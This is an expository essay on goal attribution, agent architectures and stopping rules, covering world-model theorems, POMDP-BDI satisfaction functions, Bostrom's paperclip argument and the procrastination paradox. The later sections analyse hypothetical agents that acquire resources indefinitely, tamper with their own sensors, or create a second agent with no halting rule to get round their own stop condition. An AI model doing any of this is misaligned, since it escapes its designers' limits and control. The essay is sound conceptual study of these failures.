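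The case for behaviour starts from the use of goals in prediction. People ascribe goals to each other, to animals and to chess programs to help predict what they will do, usually without looking inside them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them is a reliable way to predict it, and he was willing to include thermostats. If two systems would behave alike in every possible situation, including those nobody has observed, then saying that only one of them has a goal would make no difference to any prediction about what either will do.

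A standard objection is that this makes goals too easy to attribute, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. The usual reply is that a goal counts only if it predicts the behaviour better, or more simply, than a description of the mechanism would. By that test, "it wants less blue in the world" predicts the robot's behaviour well until the robot meets the hologram, after which "it shoots at whatever looks blue" predicts it better.

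Those who favour internal structure answer that nobody ever sees all of a system's behaviour. An observer has to extrapolate from a limited sample, and the system's internal structure can show how. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, for instance, combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. A network on its own can also play well, and it might be hard to tell from a few games whether a program is searching. But knowing that it searches helps to predict how it will handle an unfamiliar position. Two systems with general intelligence could perhaps behave alike in every situation and still work differently if one were an infinite table of situations and responses, but nobody could build such a table.

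Behavioural experiments can provide good evidence that a system has a criterion in the broad sense, but showing that the criterion is explicit requires looking inside the system. Suppose someone secretly drains the cauldron while the broom is at the river, or fills it from another source. If the broom keeps fetching water when the cauldron has been drained and stops when it has been filled, the broom is sensitive to the water level, whatever it is made of. But a kettle with a metal strip could pass all the same tests as a kettle with a thermometer and a line of code containing "100", and someone would have to open them to tell them apart.

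### The world-model theorem

Behaviour can sometimes reveal what a system must contain. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals has learned a model of its environment, and that this model can be worked out from the agent's choices.

The theorem concerns simple environments. There are finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully and get from any one to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The goals are sequences of sub-goals, or choices between such sequences, and the depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is a policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable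 chance. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the estimate recovered from the policy differs from P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that dipping a pail in the river brings up water with probability 0.8. The estimate of this probability will be within about 0.06 of the true value if the agent reaches 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101. The error is smaller for agents that can handle deeper goals.

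The proof relies on the agent's choices. Suppose the agent must dip the pail ten times and can succeed in one of two ways, by bringing up water on at most r dips or on more than r. If each dip has a 0.8 probability of bringing up water, a perfect agent will pursue "more than 2" when r is 2 and "at most 9" when r is 9. It switches when r reaches 8, the median number of successful dips. Somebody who didn't know the probability could infer from the switch that it lies between about 0.74 and 0.84.

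Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only goals for the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from its policy.

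The theorem doesn't show that an agent must store a satisfaction criterion, because whoever sets the task supplies an explicit one as input, in the form of a logical formula that is true or false of any course of events. The theorem also covers only agents that can pursue many different goals, so it doesn't apply to a broom built to fill one cauldron.

It does fit the weaker claim that an agent must be sensitive to success, at least for sub-goals before the last. If the task is to fill the cauldron and then light the fire, an agent has to change what it is doing once the cauldron is full in order to succeed. The last sub-goal does not require this. If the goal is that the fire should be alight at some time, the formula stays true once the fire is lit, whatever happens afterwards, so an agent that keeps striking matches has succeeded as fully as one that stops.

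Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They contrast their result with the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which is often taken to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby proved only that, under strong assumptions, the controller always responds to a given state in the same way. A controller that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition. The claim that every thermostat must contain a representation of its goal needs the same caution, because it can be true only in a very weak sense of "representation".

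### Stopping, reporting and being corrected

A machine can stop because a timer expires or because it reaches the end of its plan. To stop because its goal is met, it needs a part that responds to a sign of success. That part can be as simple as the bimetallic strip that switches off a kettle.

Reporting success takes more than stopping, because the report has to distinguish success from other reasons for stopping. A kettle's light goes out when the water boils, but it also goes out in a power cut. The construct of Winikoff and colleagues has separate conditions for success and failure, so a program that uses it can report which one made it stop. The report can still be mistaken, because the program tests both conditions against its beliefs, which may be false. But a machine can report success correctly without being able to state what it counts as success, as a kettle does when its light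 goes out because the water has boiled.

An explicit criterion is most useful to somebody who wants to correct the machine. If a room is too cold, its occupant can turn the thermostat's dial, whereas a kettle that switches off too early needs a new bimetallic strip. An agent of the kind that Richens and colleagues describe can be given a different formula. But changing the criterion helps only if the criterion is at fault. The threshold in Alexander's robot is easy to find, but no setting will make the robot shoot at the projector instead of the hologram. If a shopping agent wrongly believes it has paid, its goal is fine, and its programmer has to change how it forms that belief.

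An agent trained only by reward may have no setting or written goal that its developer can change directly. The developer can change the reward and train it again, but will then have to test the new agent to find out what it responds to.

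## Satisfaction values set by the designer

A program written in GOAL either believes that it has bought the book or doesn't, and it deletes the goal once it does. But many goals can be partly met, and a robot with noisy sensors is seldom certain of anything. A designer can allow for both by writing a satisfaction function, which rates how far each state satisfies a goal, from 0 to 1. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (Rens and Moodley, 2018) describes an agent built around such functions. Its example is a planetary rover with five tasks, including collecting gas from a vent, recharging its batteries and taking soil samples. The rover has to choose which task to work on, even though its motors sometimes fail and its sensors sometimes give wrong readings.

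The hybrid design has a BDI part, which keeps a set of goals and selects some as intentions, the goals the agent is actively pursuing. The other part is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of how an agent chooses actions when their results are uncertain and its sensors don't fully reveal the state of the world. *Hybrid POMDP-BDI* (Rens and Meyer, 2015) introduced the first version, which pursues one intention at a time. Rens and Moodley extend it to pursue several at once.

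### Belief states and expected satisfaction

The agent stores a belief state, B, which gives every possible state of the world a probability, and revises it after each action and observation. The satisfaction function, written Satf(I, s), gives the degree to which state s satisfies intention I. Rens and Moodley leave its definition "completely up to the agent designer", as long as higher numbers mean more satisfaction. Since the agent doesn't know which state it is in, it works with the average:

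Satf(I, B) = Σ Satf(I, s) × B(s), summed over all states s

Suppose the designer assigns a satisfaction value of 1 to a full cauldron and 0.5 to a half-full one, and the broom thinks its cauldron is full with probability 0.7 and half full with probability 0.3. Its expected satisfaction is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Another broom, certain that its cauldron is in a state worth 0.85, has the same expected satisfaction. If only a full cauldron meets the goal, the first broom has probably met it, but the second certainly hasn't. Expected satisfaction combines how good the states are with how likely they are, and neither can be recovered from the combined number.

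New information can therefore change the broom's satisfaction even when the cauldron hasn't changed. Suppose the first broom has a camera that reports "full" for 90 per cent of full cauldrons and 20 per cent of half-full ones. If the camera reports "full", the probability of a full cauldron rises to 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91, and satisfaction rises from 0.85 to about 0.96 with no water added. Any other report would lower satisfaction to about 0.61. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average 0.85, so the broom can expect to gain satisfaction from looking only if it helps the broom decide what to do next.

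The agent's planner can take this into account because it works with the whole belief state. It can find a reason for the first broom to look, but not for the second. However, the rules that determine how strongly the agent desires a goal and when it should give up use only the average.

### Adding up satisfaction along a plan

According to Rens and Moodley, the planner should choose a sequence of actions that costs little and ends in the most satisfying belief state. Their formula does something slightly different. In the first version, the value of an action a with h steps of look-ahead is:

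Q(a, B, I, h) = α × Satf(I, B) + (1 − α) × Pref(a, B) + γ × (expected value of the best continuation over h − 1 steps)

Pref measures how much the agent prefers the action itself, for example because it uses few resources, and α sets how much weight goals get relative to these preferences. The discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. For the last step, the formula has only its first two terms.

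This adds up satisfaction along the whole route instead of measuring it at the end. Suppose the broom can look three steps ahead and has two routes that differ only in satisfaction. On the first, satisfaction is 0.8 after the first action and 0.8 after the second. On the other, it is 0.5 and then 1. Leaving out the discount, the totals are 1.6 and 1.5, so the broom takes the first route and doesn't fill the cauldron. If it looked one step further and satisfaction stayed at its last value, the totals would be 2.4 and 2.5, and the broom would fill the cauldron. Whether the agent prefers meeting its goal to coming fairly close can therefore depend on how far ahead it looks.

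### Desire levels and lack of progress

Each goal g also has a desire level, D(g). In the first version, the agent updates it at every step:

D(g) ← D(g) + 1 − Satf(g, B)

A goal's level is, in effect, a running total of how far the goal has fallen short. A fully satisfied goal adds nothing to its level and a wholly unsatisfied one adds 1, so the level never falls. Rens and Moodley admit that this is unrealistic, but only the differences between goals' levels matter to the agent.

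The agent keeps its intention until progress is too slow. If it switched whenever another goal's desire level became the highest, it might go back and forth without finishing anything. It remembers a set number of recent satisfaction levels and calculates the average change from one to the next. If that average is below a threshold θ, which the designer also chooses, the agent reconsiders and selects the goal with the highest desire level. In one of Rens and Moodley's examples, an agent at the cinema wants a snack but someone has stolen its wallet. Satisfaction stops rising, so the agent turns to another goal, such as going home.

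The rule treats success and failure alike. Suppose the agent remembers four readings and θ is 0.05:

| | Recent satisfaction | Average change | Below θ? | Rise in desire at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly met | 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 | about 0.007 | Yes | 0.02 |
| Stuck | 0.30, 0.31, 0.31, 0.32 | about 0.007 | Yes | 0.68 |

If other goals have higher desire levels, the agent drops both the stuck goal and the nearly met goal. It then distinguishes them only by desire level. The stuck goal's desire level rises as much in one step as the nearly met goal's does in 34, so the stuck goal is likely to become an intention again much sooner.

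The architecture doesn't detect when a goal has been met. Rens and Moodley write that once the agent has watched a film, watching it is no longer an intention, but their rules don't check whether satisfaction has reached 1. The agent drops the goal because its satisfaction has stopped rising. If the agent remembers five readings and satisfaction jumps from 0 to 1 when the film ends, the average increase stays above 0.05 until the jump drops out of memory four steps later. Under the BDI commitment strategies, an agent drops an intention when it believes that it has succeeded or, in some versions, that it can't succeed. This agent needs neither belief to drop a goal, and an observer can't tell from the drop whether it succeeded.

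The rule is especially awkward for maintenance goals. If the goal is to keep the cauldron full and the broom does this perfectly, satisfaction is 1 at every step and the average change is 0, which counts as no progress. The agent may then switch to something else and return only after the water level has fallen and the goal's desire level has grown.

### Whether the agent ever halts

In the first version, an agent that reconsiders may select the same goal again. Suppose filling the cauldron has a desire level of 10 and is stuck at a satisfaction of 0.32, while fetching firewood has a desire level of 9 and a satisfaction of 0.5. The cauldron's desire level rises by 0.68 per step and the firewood's by 0.5, so the cauldron's level stays higher and the agent keeps selecting it.

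Rens and Moodley found in experiments that current intentions could keep other goals out in this way. For the extended version, they propose keeping a goal's desire level fixed while the agent pursues it. The desire levels of other goals rise at each step by W(g) × (1 − satisfaction), where W(g) is the goal's importance weight and the weights add up to 1. If the cauldron and the firewood each have a weight of 0.5, the firewood's desire level rises by 0.25 a step and overtakes the cauldron's after five steps.

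At each step, the extended agent considers adding the most desired goal to its intentions. The designer can list which goals are compatible so that, for example, a travelling agent doesn't try to visit its American and Chinese headquarters at the same time. The agent then removes any intention whose average progress is below θ, unless it is the only one. If the only intention is making no progress and is incompatible with the most desired goal, the agent replaces it with that goal.

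The agent therefore doesn't halt on its own, even when it has fully satisfied every goal, because it keeps one intention and goes on choosing actions. If doing nothing is an available action with zero cost, the planner may choose it repeatedly, and the agent will appear to have stopped. Without that option, the agent has to do something. The extended agent also carries out every step of a plan before seeking a new one, so if it drops an intention after the first of three steps, it still takes the other two. Rens and Moodley accept this because the plans are short.

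Rens and Meyer's agent is meant for recurring tasks, so it is less surprising that it never stops for good. They tested the first version on goals that it had to achieve repeatedly. A designer who wants the broom to fill one cauldron and then switch itself off would have to add a rule for that.

### The simulations

Rens and Moodley tested the extended agent in two simulated worlds, without its library of stored plans. The agent looked three steps ahead and remembered five satisfaction levels, with θ set to 0.05. They ran ten trials of each experiment.

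One world was a six-by-six grid. The agent's goals were to visit the four corners and collect twelve scattered items, and each trial lasted 100 actions. Moving, turning and looking each worked 95 per cent of the time. Satisfaction for a corner was 1 minus a tenth of the agent's distance from it, counted in cells along the rows and columns. Each step towards the corner therefore added 0.1, and the agent had to get two cells closer in every four actions to avoid falling below θ.

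| Weights | Visits to each weighted corner | Items collected |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting 1 | – | 11 |
| One corner 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Two corners 0.5 each | 4.1, 4.2 | 0.3 |
| One corner 0.5, collecting 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Two corners 0.33 each, collecting 0.34 | 3.5, 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Four corners and collecting 0.2 each | 2.3, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5 | 0.6 |

The agent made few visits to corners with a weight of 0, so the weights do direct it. But Rens and Moodley overstate the effect when they conclude that the agent's dedication to a goal is proportional to the goal's weight. When one corner had all the weight, the agent visited it once, and when that corner shared the weight with collecting, the agent visited it 4.6 times. Presumably it stayed put in the first case because it had no other goal to leave for. In this architecture, the agent stops pursuing a goal largely because of competing goals.

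In the other world, the agent managed three rechargeable batteries. Each battery lost one volt per unit of time in the pack and gained one per unit outside it, up to six volts. The agent's goals were to charge the batteries and to keep the pack's total voltage between 3 and 9 volts. Each trial lasted 50 actions. When the agent could pursue both goals together, the pack stayed within range 50, 65.8 and 56.6 per cent of the time with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the voltage goal. When it could pursue only one at a time, the figures were 52, 53.6 and 48.8 per cent.

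Pursuing both goals together helped most when the weights were equal. But raising the weight on the voltage goal from 0.5 to 0.8 made the agent worse at meeting that goal in both conditions, which doesn't fit the claim that a designer can set the trade-off effectively. This may be partly because the agent drops maintenance goals that show a lack of progress, and a steady voltage within range counts as a lack of progress. Some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance, since there were ten trials for each setting and no measure of how much they varied.

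These experiments show that the architecture works in small worlds, but they don't compare it with any other agent. In a paper with the same title, Moodley and Rens (2016) report that the improved version was faster and reached its goals more effectively than both a standard POMDP agent and the earlier hybrid.

### Goals that are simply met or not met

A designer can avoid the ambiguity of a value like 0.85 by allowing only two values. If Satf is 1 in states that meet the goal and 0 in all others, expected satisfaction is the probability that the goal is met. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes classical planning as a problem of this kind. Any plan that reaches a goal state is better than any that doesn't, and plans that reach one are usually equally good, though some planners prefer shorter ones. When the problem is written as a decision process, the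 goal states are "absorbing", meaning that an agent that enters one stays there, with no further rewards or costs. The designer has then built the end of the task into the model of the world, so the agent has nothing left to decide once it reaches a goal state.

When actions are unreliable, the designer can ask for a plan whose probability of success exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose a single pail fills the cauldron, each trip succeeds with probability 0.8, and the broom can't see the result. Two trips give a probability of 0.96, which is enough if τ is 0.95. If the broom had to find the plan with the highest probability, every extra trip would improve the plan, so no finite plan would be best. Boutilier and colleagues note that the optimal plan can be infinitely long when the agent can't fully observe the state. A threshold avoids that, but while an algorithm can be guaranteed to find a good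 enough plan if there is one, no algorithm can be guaranteed to stop in every case where there isn't.

A yes-or-no goal also fits some jobs badly. Boutilier and colleagues imagine an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. The lab may briefly be tidy with no mail or coffee requests waiting, but new requests will arrive. If coffee requests are frequent, the robot should wait in the coffee room, but a plan that ends when every task is done would not include this step. They also describe planners that keep explicit goals but let the designer state preferences about partial success, deadlines and resource use.

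Partial satisfaction doesn't have to be a number. Zhou and Zhang (2011), in *A Logical Study of Partial Entailment*, define it by which parts of a goal an outcome makes true. One of their examples is Laura, a student who wants top marks in mathematics and physics and would rather get them in one subject than in neither. They distinguish three grades. Weak partial entailment requires only that the outcome makes some part of the goal true. Plain partial entailment also rules out making another part false, which they call a side effect. The strong version rules out anything irrelevant to the goal as well. If the goal is that the cauldron is full and the fire is lit, the grades work out as follows:

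| Outcome | Weak | Plain | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cauldron is full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cauldron is full and the floor is swept | Yes | Yes | No |
| The cauldron is full and the fire is out | Yes | No | No |
| The floor is swept | No | No | No |

The last row depends on background knowledge. If the sorcerer always fills the cauldron once the floor is swept, sweeping the floor does partially satisfy the goal.

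These grades separate a plan that fills the cauldron and leaves the fire alone from one that fills it and puts the fire out. A single score can be the same for both plans, because a gain on one part of the goal can make up for a loss on another. But if the goal is just "full", the logic can't rank a cauldron that is 98 per cent full above one that is 30 per cent full, because neither meets that part of the goal. A satisfaction function can rank them once someone has chosen the numbers.

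### What the designer's numbers settle

As in the umbrella example, two scales that rank outcomes the same way can lead an agent to take different risks. In this architecture, they can also make it give up at different times. Suppose one broom's satisfaction equals the fraction of the cauldron that is full, and another's equals the square of that fraction. Both scales rank water levels in the same order.

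Suppose the water rises from empty to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. On the first scale, satisfaction rises by 0.1 a step. On the second, it goes from 0 to 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, an average rise of 0.03 a step. With θ at 0.05 and a memory of four readings, the first broom carries on, while the second counts as making too little progress, even though both are filling the cauldron at the same speed.

The designer's numbers determine which outcomes the agent prefers, which gambles it takes, when it switches to another goal and when it gives up, but the state with the highest number may not be the one the designer wanted. In the battery simulation, satisfaction for charging was the fraction of the three batteries that were out of the pack. That is a reasonable enough measure of whether the batteries are charging, but it doesn't measure whether they are charged. Three flat batteries that the agent had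 just taken out would score 1, and three fully charged ones inside the pack would score 0.

The grid world has a similar oddity. Satisfaction for collecting depended on the distance to the nearest item, so it was 1 when the agent stood on an item and fell when the agent picked that item up. The agent still collected 11 of the 12 items when collecting had all the weight, so something else must have made it pick them up, possibly action costs, but Rens and Moodley don't give the costs they used.

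In the first version of the architecture, a goal was a set of values, such as a battery level of 13 and a southward heading, so anyone could check the satisfaction function against it. In the extended version, a goal is only a name, like "charge", and the satisfaction function gives the name its meaning. The agent therefore contains no separate statement of the goal to check the function against. To find out whether the function is wrong, someone has to ask the designer what the goal was meant to achieve.

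## Why a maximiser may have no reason to stop

Rens and Moodley's agent switches to another goal when satisfaction of its current goal has more or less stopped rising. An agent that maximises expected utility has no such rule. If it has only one goal, it will keep pursuing that goal as long as any action would raise its expected utility, even slightly.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that capable agents with almost any final goal would have reason to acquire resources, and a footnote extends the argument to a goal that looks easy to finish, "to make 32 paperclips". After building them, the agent could use spare resources to check that it really has 32 and that they meet the specification, and to correct any mistake it finds. It could then keep running more batches of tests. Each batch would bring much less benefit than the last, but unless some other action had a higher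 expected utility, "the agent would keep testing and re-testing", and would keep acquiring resources for the tests.

Bostrom claims only that the agent could do this "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". In the main text, he gives a reason for expecting the agent to give up little. An agent that could build self-replicating space probes might need only one successful launch to gradually colonise much of the observable universe. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant resources to build defences for what it had and computers for planning.

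### The premises

Applied to any goal that an agent can meet, the argument runs:

1. The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, and nothing else counts.
2. It is never completely certain that the goal is met.
3. It can always do something that makes success more probable.
4. Doing so costs it nothing, or less than it gains.
5. So it always has something better to do than stop.

The second premise follows from Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving anything a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles it. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Suppose the broom sees water at the brim. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the cauldron is full is now

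P(full given sight) = P(sight given full) × P(full) / [P(sight given full) × P(full) + P(sight given not full) × P(not full)]

If the broom had any doubt beforehand, this probability equals 1 only if the broom could never see water at the brim of a cauldron that isn't full. A faulty camera could show it that, so some doubt remains. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, another transcript of Soares's talk at Google, adds that the cauldron might have a leak, or that "fullness" might require water slightly above the brim. Adding more water might remove the doubt about what "fullness" requires, which no camera could do.

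Some agents don't follow Cromwell's rule. The shopping agent written in GOAL can drop its goal because it cannot represent doubt that it has bought the book.

### The cauldron worked out

Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron and is 99 per cent sure of it. Its doubt, the probability that the cauldron isn't full, is 0.01. Suppose also that each extra bucket halves the doubt. With utility 1 for full and 0 otherwise,

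EU after n extra buckets = 1 − 0.01/2^n

Bucket n therefore adds 0.01/2^(n−1) − 0.01/2^n = 0.01/2^n. The first extra bucket adds 0.005 and the tenth about 0.00001. If the broom loses nothing by pouring another bucket, no number of buckets is best, so it never stops.

Now suppose each bucket carries a penalty of 0.0001 on the same scale. Bucket n is worth pouring only if 0.01/2^n is more than 0.0001, so 2^n must be less than 100. The sixth bucket adds about 0.00016 and the seventh would add about 0.00008, so the broom stops after six, when it is about 99.98 per cent sure that the cauldron is full. Cromwell's rule therefore leads to endless pouring only with the further premise that pouring carries no penalty.

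How small the penalty can be depends on how quickly the doubt falls. If the doubt falls more slowly, to 0.01/(n + 1) after n extra buckets, the nth extra bucket reduces it by 0.01/(n(n + 1)).

| Cost of a bucket | Extra buckets if each halves the doubt | Extra buckets if the doubt falls to 0.01/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | 13 | 99 |
| 0.0000000001 | 26 | 9,999 |
| 0 | No end | No end |

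When the doubt halves with each bucket, even a tiny penalty makes the agent stop fairly soon, after twenty-six extra buckets, though that many would still make a mess. With the slower fall in doubt, the agent pours nearly ten thousand extra buckets under the same penalty.

If the penalty for each further bucket keeps shrinking, the agent may never stop pouring. For example, if the penalty for bucket n is 0.005/2^n, it is always half of what the bucket adds. Bostrom seems to have something similar in mind. He argues that resources would keep getting easier to acquire, so the agent might go on adding safeguards indefinitely despite steeply declining returns.

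Rounding in a real computer might stop the broom by accident. If the broom stores the probability of a full cauldron in the usual 64-bit format, the number rounds to exactly 1 after 48 halvings of the doubt, and the next bucket seems to add nothing. But rounding isn't a reliable way to stop the broom, because a program that stored the doubt instead of the probability could keep halving it for much longer.

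### What counts as a cost

A bad side effect deters the broom only if it lowers the number that the broom maximises. The wet floor and the apprentice's shouts don't lower it, because the scoring function depends only on the cauldron. Soares compares that function with a longer one for what Mickey cares about, which includes −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for somebody's death. Suppose the broom's function included the −10, and each extra bucket had one chance in 100,000 of causing a flood. The flood risk from each bucket would lower the expected score by 10 × 0.00001, or 0.0001, and the broom would stop after six buckets.

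A second goal can also keep the broom from pouring, but only while working on that goal is a better use of its time. If the broom also has to light a fire, another trip to the river delays the fire. But once the fire is almost certainly alight, both goals are still slightly in doubt, and the broom can divide its time between them forever.

Extra effort may also put the original goal at risk. A broom that keeps rushing around could knock the cauldron over, and an agent that seized a planet to recount its paperclips might provoke people into destroying the paperclips. If another trip would reduce the chance that the cauldron is full more than it would increase it, the broom's own goal gives it a reason to stop fetching water. It might still find a safer way to improve its chances, such as guarding the door.

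The argument therefore doesn't establish that every maximiser with a limited goal would try to acquire everything it can reach. It works for an agent that has cheap, safe ways of reducing its doubt and nothing better to do. Machines use power and wear out, but these costs count for the agent only if they reduce its chances of success or the designer has included them in its utility function. (Agents that don't maximise can have other faults, and language-model agents can stop too early.)

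### Acting again and checking again

The broom pours more water, whereas the paperclip agent runs more tests. Pouring another bucket makes the cauldron more likely to be full. Looking again doesn't do so by itself, as in the earlier camera example, and is useful only if it might change what the broom does next.

In another footnote, Bostrom gives the usual measure of the value of information, which is the expected utility of the best decision made with the information minus that of the best decision made without it. In standard models this value is never negative, and it is zero if the information would not affect any decision.

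Suppose the broom's doubt is 0.01 and one more bucket would certainly fill the cauldron if it isn't full already. The broom has a camera that gives the right report nine times in ten, whether or not the cauldron is full. A report of "not full" raises the doubt to about 0.083, and a report of "full" lowers it to about 0.001. What the broom should do next depends on the cost of a bucket:

| Cost of a bucket | After "full" | After "not full" | Value of looking |
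|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Pour | Pour | 0 |
| 0.02 | Rest | Pour | About 0.007 |
| 0.1 | Rest | Rest | 0 |

If using water carries no penalty, the broom pours forever and never needs to check the cauldron. Even if there is a penalty, when it is small enough the broom pours regardless of what the camera shows, so it has no use for the camera.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove a related result about how the stakes affect whether an agent should rely on a stored memory that may be out of date, such as a delivery address. The agent can act on the memory, check it first or decline to act. The same sixty-day-old address may be good enough for sending routine printed documents but not for sending something valuable.

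For example, suppose the address is wrong with probability 0.1, declining loses 1 unit of utility, and a check loses 0.05 and is right nine times in ten. If a wrong delivery would lose less than about 2.6 units, the agent should send the parcel without checking. Between 2.6 and 77, it should check, and send the parcel only if the check confirms the address. Above 77, it should decline without checking, because sending the parcel would be barely worthwhile, if at all, even after a confirmation.

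Checking is therefore worthwhile only within a middle range of stakes, and a check that uses many resources may not be worthwhile at any stakes. The exception is a perfect check that uses few enough resources. It remains worthwhile however high the stakes become, because a confirmation removes all the risk.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on simulated software tasks. When they changed only the size of the possible loss, the agent checked 0 per cent of low-loss cases, 15.8 per cent of medium-loss cases and 62.8 per cent of high-loss cases. This increase fits the lower end of the range, but the losses weren't high enough to show checking becoming less common again.

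Their proof concerns a single check, but Bostrom's agent can run as many as it likes. Suppose it wants exactly 32 paperclips, so a 33rd would spoil the set. It is 99.99 per cent sure that it has 32, and thinks that otherwise it has 31. It can recount them by a method that is right nine times in ten. If a recount gives 31, the odds that one is missing rise ninefold, but only to about 9 in 10,000, so the agent still shouldn't add a clip. A single recount is worth nothing, because neither result would change what the agent does. But five recounts in a row that gave 31 would raise the odds to about 6 to 1, and then the agent should add one. A long enough run of recounts always has some expected value, so if recounting has no downside, the agent has a reason to begin a run.

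This assumes that errors in the recounts are independent. A camera with a fixed fault might give the same wrong number every time, and the agent would need a different instrument to discover the mistake. That gives it a reason to acquire more resources, as Bostrom suggests.

An agent that considers only one check at a time would stop sooner. In one set of tests by Wang and colleagues, a system that valued each check separately carried out only 17 per cent of the safe actions. When it could also consider pairs of checks, it carried out all the safe actions, and its average spending on checks rose from 0.059 to 1.213. So whether another check seems worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans, as well as on its goal and how uncertain it is.

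### Whether an agent must know that it is certain enough

Since the doubt never disappears, a designer might change the goal from "achieve G" to "achieve G with probability p", where p is, say, 0.95. Programmers routinely write programs that halt when a condition is met, but readers of Bostrom's footnote have raised a puzzle about whether this agent would halt. The agent can't be fully certain that it is 95 per cent certain, so it seems that it must check that too, then check whether it is certain enough of the result, and so on forever.

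The reply is that the agent only has to be 95 per cent certain, and doesn't have to know that it is. The broom's program can include a line that halts it when the stored probability reaches 0.95, whether or not the broom has any beliefs about that number. A kettle works in much the same way, switching off when its metal strip bends, with no separate check that the strip has bent.

This is right for a program with such a line. A memory fault might make the broom halt too early or too late, but it wouldn't start a regress, because no part of the program responds to the possibility of a fault. People can also stop without asking themselves how sure they are, as when someone is sure enough that she has locked the door and walks away.

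The reply fails if the designer puts the threshold into the utility function and leaves the agent maximising. Let the utility be 1 if the broom's probability for a full cauldron is at least 0.95, and 0 otherwise. The broom then maximises the probability that its own memory contains a high enough number. Cromwell's rule applies to its memory as well as to the cauldron, so even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the number is 0.96, it still has a reason to make more certain. One belief about its own state is enough to cause this problem, without an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. The broom might also find that the easiest way to raise the number is to tamper with its camera.

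A designer could avoid this by assuming that the broom is always certain of its own current probabilities, as many formal models do. If the utility depends only on the current probability, the utility is certain to be 1 once that probability passes 0.95, and nothing the broom does can improve on that. But resting is no better than any other action that leaves the probability high enough, so the broom has no reason to stop pouring either.

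A threshold can therefore stop the broom if the program halts on reaching it, but not if it is only part of what the broom maximises. Even a line of code that halts the program may not be enough if the broom takes that line into account and still maximises the probability of a full cauldron. Before its estimate of that probability reaches 0.95, it could enchant a second broom that has no such line. Arbital's remedy is to have the broom accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 instead of maximising.

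### Failures that involve no doubt

Even without uncertainty, an agent may never finish. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John L. Pollock published in 1983. A good wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. The puzzle is when its owner should drink it.

Suppose someone who lives forever owns a bottle of wine. Drinking it on day n is worth 1 − 1/2^n, never drinking it is worth 0, and she knows this. Drinking tomorrow is always better than drinking today, so no day is best. If she waits whenever waiting is better, she never drinks the wine and gets the worst possible result. She would do very well by picking almost any day and keeping to it. Drinking on day 10, for example, is worth more than 0.999.

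The broom with free water also has no best number of buckets, but it loses nothing by continuing. Its cauldron is probably full the whole time, and each trip makes this more likely. The broom meets its goal but doesn't stop, unlike the owner of the wine, who never meets her goal and knows that she hasn't.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step. At each step the agent can either use up the whole reservoir or maintain it, which carries a fixed penalty. An agent that believes it has forever takes the penalty at every step and never uses the reservoir. A fixed penalty was enough to stop the broom, and it would also get the agent to drink the wine. With a penalty of 0.01 a day, waiting for day 7 isn't worthwhile, because the wine improves by only 0.008. But a fixed penalty doesn't make the agent use the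 reservoir, because the gain from waiting doubles at every step.

The same paper has a version with a coin. The agent starts with $2 in winnings and can quit before any flip. If the coin comes up tails on flip k, the agent loses all its winnings and another $k. Suppose heads triples the winnings. Another flip then always has a higher expected value than quitting, but an agent that never quits is practically certain to flip tails eventually and end up with less than nothing.

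### The procrastination paradox

The owner of the wine waits because waiting brings a better result. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that gains nothing by waiting but sees no harm in it. Its goal is to press a certain button, and it doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step.

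The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it is fine to wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

In one formal model, an agent presses a button by default and does something else only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. Waiting is as good as pressing only if the agent's later self acts well, so the agent has to rely on whatever its later self will prove. If the agent's system of logic includes the principle that everything provable in that system is true, the agent can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and it waits forever.

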